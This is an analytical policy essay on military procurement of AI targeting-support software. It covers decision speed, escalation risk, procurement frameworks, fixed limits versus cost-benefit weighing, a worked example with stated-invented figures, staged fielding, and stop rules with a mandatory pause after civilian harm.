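Deciding faster helps only if it meets a deadline. Suppose an enemy launcher drives away 20 minutes after firing, and a missile needs 4 minutes to reach it. The headquarters then has 16 minutes to decide. Cutting the decision from 40 minutes to 15, the aim used earlier, turns a certain miss into a likely hit. Cutting it from 15 minutes to 5 adds much less. If the launcher leaves after 10 minutes, the first cut achieves nothing, because 15 minutes is still too slow.

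A military that wins engagements through speed may still not win the war. The United States struck thousands of targets in Iran very quickly, but Iran was still attacking American forces nine months later. Ukraine's experience is more favourable to speed, since an outnumbered defender benefits from finding attackers sooner. Kreps, who favours rapid adoption with safeguards, calls speed "a necessary but not sufficient condition for advantage".

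Speed can itself be dangerous between nuclear powers. If each side believes the other could find and destroy its launchers within minutes, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Garcia warns that leaders may feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge, correctly, that it was a false alarm. A system that recommended an immediate response would have made that judgement harder to defend. Language models have also chosen forceful options in simulated crises, though those simulations are weak evidence of what a real staff would do.

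A less familiar risk is that AI could obscure the signals governments send each other. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found Chinese requests for software to analyze news and social media in bulk and predict political events. If Chinese leaders came to rely on such software, they might see only a rising score in place of a carefully worded American statement meant to calm a crisis.

AI could also give leaders more time to think. If a warning leaves ten minutes and software cuts the analysis from eight minutes to two, the leader has eight minutes to think instead of two. As with the hours saved in targeting, the benefit depends on someone reserving that time for thinking, and the usual excuse for not reserving it is that a rival is moving fast.

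### Options between racing and abstaining

A ministry that takes its rivals seriously has at least five options between buying everything now and buying nothing. Its own auditors can verify most of them, but a rival can verify very few.

**The ministry needs to match only the functions that matter to the outcome.** The best response to a rival's system is often something other than a copy of it. If China gets better at finding ships by satellite, copying the software won't hide American ships, but decoys and deception might. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul recommend investing in these. To test whether a function matters, the ministry can run the same exercise twice, giving the opposing team the rival's supposed capability in only one of the runs. If the results barely differ, the ministry doesn't need to respond to that function.

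**Defensive uses are the better first purchase.** Software that tracks incoming missiles, finds intruders on a network or looks for errors in target records meets much of the threat with less risk to foreign civilians. It still needs testing, because mistakes in air defense can kill friendly forces, as when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft. Auditors can verify that the software is limited to defense by checking which weapons its output can reach. A rival can see where interceptors are and roughly how far they fly, but not what the code does. Defensive software can also support attacks, because software that tracks an incoming rocket can work out where it was launched, and that site can then be targeted.

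A ministry can prepare to field a system quickly by connecting its databases, hiring testers and training reviewers before it decides on one. If this preparation cut the time to field a system from 24 months to six, the ministry would be exposed for 18 months less should a rival's system prove decisive. It would also have saved the purchase price if the rival's system proved useless. APLN's *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* similarly advises Australia to meet set standards for its shared data before it authorises riskier uses of AI.

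An annual drill can verify this readiness. Auditors would pick an unfamiliar product and time how long the staff take to install it on a test network and finish the trials. The option is least suitable for a country that could be at war within six months. Such a country may do better to buy a narrow system now and limit its use.

**States can share testing with allies.** The United States, Canada and Britain have already tested AI for battle management together in Nevada (Henley 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* points out that existing defence agreements could support joint testing, data sharing and staff exchanges, so allies may not need a new treaty. In a second September report, on coalition operations, CSET concludes that the main obstacles to using these systems together are political or bureaucratic.

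Kreps suggests giving identical inputs to several units and comparing their responses. Allies could verify each other's results by running the same sealed set of cases and exchanging raw scores, including failures. Some will be reluctant to share failures, and each still needs to test on its own terrain. But if they agree on a pass mark, no ally gains standing by skipping the test, which removes one source of haste.

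**One option is to agree limits with the rival.** On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The statement required little of either country, since neither is known to have wanted to give that decision to a machine, but it showed that rivals in an AI race can reach some agreement. It does not cover software that shapes what the human sees, so a president who had only six minutes and a one-line summary to decide from would still satisfy its wording.

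The Lima statement has no inspection procedure, and one would be hard to design. Inspectors can count missiles, but software is harder to verify because a state could show them one version of a program and install another later. They might do better to check procedures and equipment, for example by watching a drill in which two officers must each act physically before an order can go out. Even that would require more openness than either country has offered.

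Limits on how militaries act are easier to verify than limits on their software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, such as not simulating attacks on each other, and their navies met regularly to discuss breaches. Each side could see whether the other kept the rules without inspecting its ships. A similar agreement for AI might bar strikes on early-warning radars, or require a hotline call within an hour of an incident caused by an automated system. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul think that binding agreements with China are unlikely but that talks could still produce shared norms. The Political Declaration starts to set norms among its members, although it has no checks on compliance.

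A state can also disclose some of its own practice without waiting for an agreement. APLN advises Australia to publish a short set of principles on how it uses AI in decision support. A rival may not believe the principles at first, but it can compare them with what Australian forces do in exercises and operations, and several years of visible compliance would be better evidence than a promise.

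## Making the decision, fielding in stages and stopping

Before deciding, a ministry should have a statement of what it expects to gain from the system, an estimate of how many nominated targets will be false, trial results, a legal opinion and a draft contract. It will still have to judge how many mistaken strikes a faster campaign is worth. Published frameworks help buyers work out what to ask, but are much less help in judging whether the answers are good enough.

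### What five frameworks ask of a buyer

In a 2025 brief for commanders, CSET recommends asking whether the software has a well-defined task, whether its data supports its conclusions, and how people and software perform together. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose rules for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) describes its own toolkit in *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"). Australia's method comes from *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which reports on a workshop of 104 people and is not official policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made 16 recommendations on decision support in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

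| Framework | What a buyer would do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Authorise the software for a set time, place and context, and certify operators and units | A responsible-AI officer in each unit, who reports incidents to a higher authority |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Name one accountable person for each engagement, and review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle | Lawyers, in a mandatory review, and auditors using the logs |
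| CDAO | List every risk with its likelihood, its impact and a response | Mostly the project team itself |
| Devitt and colleagues | Fill in a checklist and a risk matrix, and require a fuller legal and ethical plan for large, risky projects | Defence officials, who read the contractor's plan |
| ICRC | Decide first whether to use such a tool at all, and rule out some uses | Legal reviewers before use, and users after operations |

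All five call for tests, records and clear human responsibility, and for checks that continue after the purchase. For example, the last step of the American toolkit is continuous monitoring, and the Red Cross wants a new test whenever the software's function or intended use changes.

The Red Cross and the CDAO disagree about pace. The Red Cross recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. The CDAO presents responsible AI as a way to get more capability to the troops, because they will use tools they trust. Both could be right, but a headquarters that slows down at the approval stage loses some of the speed it bought the system for.

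They also disagree about legal review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make it mandatory for decision support, and the Red Cross says states must review any such software that is part of the process of using a weapon. In its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), the Australian Department of Defence tells staff to seek advice on an Article 36 review for AI "in a weapon system", which might not include a program that only recommends targets.

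The Australian policy makes one official accountable for a system at each stage of its life cycle and requires that official to document the handover to the next. Rosen and Anderson-Samways instead want a named person accountable for each engagement. A ministry needs both, because the officer accountable for a strike can't repair a database, and the official who could repair it probably won't see the target.

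The American toolkit is a self-evaluation, so a team that wants its project to go ahead also grades the project's risks. Its name changed in 2026 from the Responsible AI Toolkit to the AI Assurance Toolkit. The CDAO earlier said the toolkit would help with "risks and ethical considerations". Its newer description mentions only risks, though it still refers to the department's ethical principles. The new wording isn't evidence that the toolkit's questions changed.

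None of the five frameworks gives a maximum share of false targets, a minimum review time, or the military gain that would justify a given risk. The CDAO asks whether each requirement has "benchmarks of success and failure" but leaves the team to choose them. It suggests only that the team "consider establishing a procedure" for ethical trade-offs. The Australian method requires its fuller plan when the ethical risk is above "a certain threshold", but doesn't define that threshold. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review each target "carefully", but don't set a minimum time for doing so.

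Leaving the numbers out is reasonable because no single figure would suit both a radar on a hilltop and an apartment building. But without numbers, two teams could fill in the same form honestly and reach opposite conclusions, because one calls a 2% error rate low and the other calls it high. Devitt and colleagues warn that adopting AI too late may leave a force at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. A ministry has to decide how much of one risk it will accept to reduce the other.

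### Limits that no gain can override

One way to combine the findings is to set fixed limits that hold however large the military benefit. The Red Cross proposes two limits for decision-support software, that it never be built into the command and control of nuclear weapons and that its output never feed directly into a weapon that targets people autonomously. The Red Cross also says that this output must never be the only basis for a legal judgement about a target.

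Some campaigners go much further. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to halt AI-driven target recommendations. Both proposals would last until adequate international rules are in place, so they are less absolute than the Red Cross's two exclusions. Either would rule out options C and D, in which the software nominates targets, but would probably still allow option B, in which people nominate targets and the software only looks for reasons to doubt their choices.

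The moral argument for fixed limits is that some decisions shouldn't depend on a calculation. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on a Red Cross blog, warns that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are deciding. The essay is about autonomous weapons. The argument is weaker when a person has the time and evidence to refuse each strike, but it applies fairly well to a headquarters where reviewers approve everything.

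There is also a practical argument, which will probably persuade more generals. The people who estimate the gain are often the people who want the system, and nobody knows the wartime error rate before the war. A commander under pressure can always find a reason to treat the gain in the current case as exceptional. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes a related argument, based on military effectiveness, for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. It points out that autonomy is most useful when events move fast or communications fail, which is also when the models are most fragile and operators are most inclined to trust them.

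### Weighing gains against harm, and doing it second

The other way is to compare each option's expected gain with its expected harm and choose the best balance. Supporters of this approach can point out that a fixed limit may also lead to deaths. Lauren Spink, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, said AI could help militaries "improve their track record" in the Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The Red Cross also accepts that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm. If so, a ban would prevent some software mistakes but also allow some human mistakes that the software would have caught.

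*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) extends this reasoning to the area where the Red Cross is strictest. It argues that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some contexts, and that the drawbacks and benefits depend on a country's forces and doctrine. The uses it considers lower-risk have small stakes, commercial equivalents, time for human review and clear criteria for success. If they fail, operators can isolate them and limit the damage. Software that predicts when a command post's radios need repair might meet all these conditions and still breach a complete ban.

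The same conditions are useful for screening targeting software. A program that looks for outdated records has clear criteria, and staff can switch it off without stopping the headquarters' work. A program that ranks hundreds of targets an hour leaves little time for review.

If a decision rests only on weighing gains against harms, a large enough estimate of the gain can justify almost anything. Fixed limits avoid this problem, but they don't help in choosing among the options they allow. It therefore makes sense to apply limits first and weigh what remains. The limits should be few and cover uses that the law forbids, errors that nobody could reverse, and functions that nobody can test, which may include scoring individuals.

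An auditor also has to be able to check each limit. "Never the sole basis" is too vague if a reviewer can satisfy it by reading the software's own summary. "At least one piece of evidence that the software did not use" is much better. Some limits change the options. A minimum review time, for example, turns option D into option C, because it caps how many targets a fixed number of reviewers can process a day.

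Someone still has to weigh costs and benefits when choosing the limits, but they can do it in peacetime, in front of a parliament, without a strike decision pending.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry has applied its limits and all four options remain. The figures below are invented and assume that the software's checks halve the current error rate under B, that C's cap gives reviewers time to lower it further, and that D's pace reverses some of that improvement. A "wrong" strike is one on a false target.

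| Option | Strikes a day | Share wrong | Wrong strikes a day | Days to strike 2,000 targets | Wrong strikes on those 2,000 | Wrong strikes in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no AI for targeting | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| B: AI checks only | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| C: AI nominates, with a cap | 60 | 1% | 0.6 | 33 | 20 | 60 |
| D: AI nominates, no cap | 200 | 2% | 4 | 10 | 40 | 400 |

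D produces five times as many wrong strikes a day as A. If the force has a fixed list of 2,000 targets and stops when it reaches the end, D produces half as many wrong strikes in total as A and finishes 90 days sooner. If the war lasts 100 days and the force keeps finding targets, D produces 400 wrong strikes and A produces 80.

The judgment on D therefore depends on whether the software shortens the campaign or lengthens the target list. D's error rate is half of A's, so D produces fewer mistakes overall only if its list is less than twice as long as A's. C's error rate is a quarter of A's, so its list could be almost four times as long as A's and still produce fewer mistakes.

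Recent wars give some reason to expect longer target lists. Israel struck far more targets in its recent war in Gaza than it had in 2014, and in Iran the fighting continued after American forces nearly ran out of targets. Neither case shows what would have happened without targeting software, and the governments' aims differed between wars. But a ministry that assumes a fixed list should say who will stop the force from adding to it. For example, it could require a minister's approval to extend the list by more than a quarter.

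### Changing the gain and the error rate

Suppose that enemy fire kills some of the country's own people every day until the force has struck all 2,000 targets, and that each wrong strike kills three civilians. If enemy fire kills one person a day, C leads to about 93 deaths (60 from wrong strikes and 33 from enemy fire) and D to 130. If it kills ten a day, C leads to about 393 deaths and D to 220. D leads to fewer deaths than C if enemy fire kills more than about 2.6 people a day.

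This is the best case for D, and a strong one for a country under heavy missile attack, but it no longer holds if the list keeps growing. Over 100 days, wrong strikes would kill 1,200 civilians under D and 180 under C, so D would have to save about ten more people a day than C to make up the difference. If enemy fire kills only ten people a day in total, D would have to stop all of it while C stopped none.

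The calculation counts every death equally, which many governments would not do. They may give more weight to their own citizens' deaths, but they should then record that weight where parliament can see it. The calculation also leaves out civilians killed near real targets. It can inform the choice of a system but cannot justify a particular strike, because each strike must still be lawful on its own facts.

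The error rates matter just as much. If hurried reviewers let D's rate rise from 2% to 5%, D makes 100 mistakes on the fixed list, more than A. If C's rate is 1.4% rather than 1%, C makes 84 mistakes in 100 days and loses its advantage over A. A trial may not detect such a difference. In 500 strikes, a 1% rate would produce about five mistakes and a 2% rate about ten, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

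With these figures, B is the safest choice in a long war, and C is better if finishing sooner matters and the list stays fairly short. Choosing D requires good evidence that speed will end the campaign. A ministry without that evidence can start with B, which also lets it check whether its error estimates for C are realistic.

### Fielding in four stages

Staged fielding gives the software more influence only as evidence accumulates. The pass marks here are illustrative.

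| Stage | What the software does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Running unseen | Makes nominations that the targeting staff never see | A sample of its nominations contains no larger share of false targets than the staff's own |
| Checking | Raises doubts about targets that people have nominated | At least one warning in three is correct, and reviewers still catch as many planted errors as before |
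| Limited nomination | Nominates a few types of target, in one area, under a cap | Investigators find no more than 10 wrong strikes in 1,000 |
| Wider use | Covers one more type of target or area, or works under a higher cap | The same evidence again for each extension |

**Running unseen.** The software runs on live data alongside the existing process, out of the staff's sight, and a separate team compares its nominations with theirs. This reveals the software's errors without putting anyone at risk. Sometimes the software will flag a building as a school just as the staff are about to approve it as a target. The team must then warn the staff and record the warning, even though this spoils the comparison. This stage can't show how people will react to the software, because nobody is using it.

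**Checking.** Staff now see the software's warnings but not its nominations, as in option B. The ministry learns whether reviewers understand the warnings and whether they become careless once they know a machine is also looking. After applying its method to a tactical command tool, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group concluded that the fastest or most accurate algorithm isn't necessarily the best aid to a decision-maker. A slightly weaker program that officers can understand may lead to fewer wrong strikes.

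**Limited nomination.** Moving from checking to nominating targets changes the software's purpose, so under the Red Cross's recommendations it would need a new test and a new legal review. The first targets should be objects such as radars and launchers, whose identity investigators can confirm afterwards. Ten wrong strikes in 1,000 would suggest a true error rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, well below the 4% in option A. At 60 strikes a day, the force would carry out 1,000 strikes in 17 days, but establishing what each target was could take months.

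Kreps suggests basing officers' next step on the software's confidence score. High confidence could authorise immediate action, medium confidence would require human review, and low confidence would mean collecting more intelligence. A common rule would stop units from treating the same score differently. But acting immediately on high confidence is risky because software can assign high confidence to wrong answers, as the experimental Air Force program did. It also seems to conflict with the Red Cross's rule against relying on the software alone. In the early stages, a high score should at most shorten the human review.

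**Wider use** need not end in option D. A ministry may find that a certain cap suits its reviewers and stay there for good.

A country at peace can complete the first two stages on surveillance of a neighbour's forces, and rehearse the third at a firing range. It can't collect the wartime evidence needed for wider use, so it should expect to enter a war with a cap on its use of the system. Each authorisation should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless someone outside the command renews it, so that a trial doesn't become permanent because nobody reviewed it.

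### Signs of trouble

Three signs deserve regular attention: rising approval rates, shorter reviews and unofficial use.

Approval rates are the easiest measure to count but the most likely to be misread. Suppose the software nominates 100 targets a day, ten of them false, and reviewers approve every real one. If they catch 85% of the false ones, they approve an average of 91.5 targets a day, of which 1.5 are false. If they grow careless and catch only 60%, they approve 94, of which four are false. False approvals have nearly tripled, but the approval rate has risen by only 2.5 percentage points.

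Better software would raise the approval rate by more. If it nominated only five false targets a day and reviewers still caught 85% of them, they would approve almost 96 nominations a day. A rising approval rate could therefore be good or bad news, and the ministry needs to plant errors to tell which.

The ministry should interpret review times with the same care. Reviews can average 30 minutes even if the night shift spends only three minutes on each, so it should look at the shortest tenth of reviews and at each shift separately. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open while they do something else, so the logs should also show whether they opened the underlying images.

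Unofficial use is harder to see. Kreps describes "shadow" adoption, in which units adapt commercial or open-source tools without formal purchasing, such as using a language model to draft intelligence summaries. Ukrainian soldiers similarly adopted messaging apps for convenience. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russia could exploit it. Unapproved tools leave no official log, so their mistakes won't appear in the ministry's figures. Staff can also misuse an approved tool, for example by asking a program built for checking to choose the next building to strike.

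Kreps recommends giving units secure, approved tools for common tasks and having them report any unofficial use that continues. Units are more likely to report it if they are first asked what the approved tool lacked. A sudden improvement in one unit's output, with no change in its staff or software, is a good reason to visit.

### Stop rules

A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, under which the force suspends a system until someone has reviewed it. Setting it in advance matters because the officers who would have to stop the system are usually busy and under pressure to continue. The Red Cross recommends a process for suspending a system when problems with reliability, safety or legal compliance appear. The force would resume using it only after modifying it, then testing and reviewing it again.

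A stop doesn't have to shut everything down. The table pairs some possible triggers with responses of different sizes.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer than 70 of 100 planted errors | Stop new nominations until the headquarters adds reviewers or lowers the cap |
| More than 1% of nominations have no complete log | Go back to the checking stage |
| The enemy finds a way to fool the software about one type of target | Stop nominating that type |
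| A strike hits a protected site because of a false identification | Suspend nominations of similar targets and investigate |

A good trigger goes off when something is wrong and rarely otherwise. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors on average have less than a 1% chance of catching fewer than 70 in a batch of 100. For reviewers who average only 60%, the chance is about 97%. With a new batch every week, the 80% reviewers would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of causing at least one false alarm a year. The ministry should accept that risk, because a headquarters that can't manage a few days without the software has a more serious problem than a false alarm.

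The officer responsible for the system should be able to stop it without asking the operational commander. Restarting it should require a second signature from outside the command, because otherwise the people who want the system back would decide whether it is ready.

### A mandatory pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that Congress require the military to temporarily stop using an AI system for similar missions if credible evidence shows that a strike involving it gravely harmed civilians. Independent reviewers would examine the data and how officers approved the strike, and the government would have to tell the public what part the system played. Hudson borrows the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than an agreed limit, its engineers stop releasing new features until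 they understand and fix the problem.

No such rule applied after Minab. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that influence target development and engagement recommendations. Hudson calls this a start, but points out that it would not automatically pause anything. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also called for robust guardrails in the bill.

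The main objection to an automatic pause is that an enemy could exploit it. The enemy could fake a massacre the day before an offensive, or move families into a building where it stores rockets. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that America's future adversaries will use human shields and disinformation "at an unprecedented scale" to undermine support for American operations. Pausing after every report of mass deaths would give them another reason to use both.

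Careful wording can address much of this. Hudson's requirement of credible evidence should exclude most fakes, if someone outside the command can check it quickly. Human shields are a harder problem, because the deaths are real even when the software identified the target correctly. A ministry could limit the trigger to strikes on wrongly identified targets, or to harm far above the official estimate. If an enemy tricked the software into nominating a clinic, the pause would be justified, because the enemy would have found a fault it could use again.

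The pause should cover only similar targets. After a strike like the one on Minab, the force could suspend AI nominations of fixed sites with old records but keep using the software against launchers that are firing. It could take 72 hours for a first review to check whether the same fault affects other targets on the list. Someone outside the command would then decide whether to extend the pause.

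During the pause, the force should suspend nominations but keep the checking software running, which is option B, unless the checks are what failed. In the worked example, a week of option C produces about 4.2 wrong strikes, and a week of B produces 2.8. Going back to option A for that week would produce 5.6, so the pause would make things worse unless C's true error rate is higher than the ministry thought.

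A government facing invasion will want the power to waive the pause. It can have that power if a minister signs each waiver, gives reasons and informs a parliamentary committee within days. If ministers waive the pause every time it applies, the ministry should not count it as reducing harm when it next estimates the system's harm.
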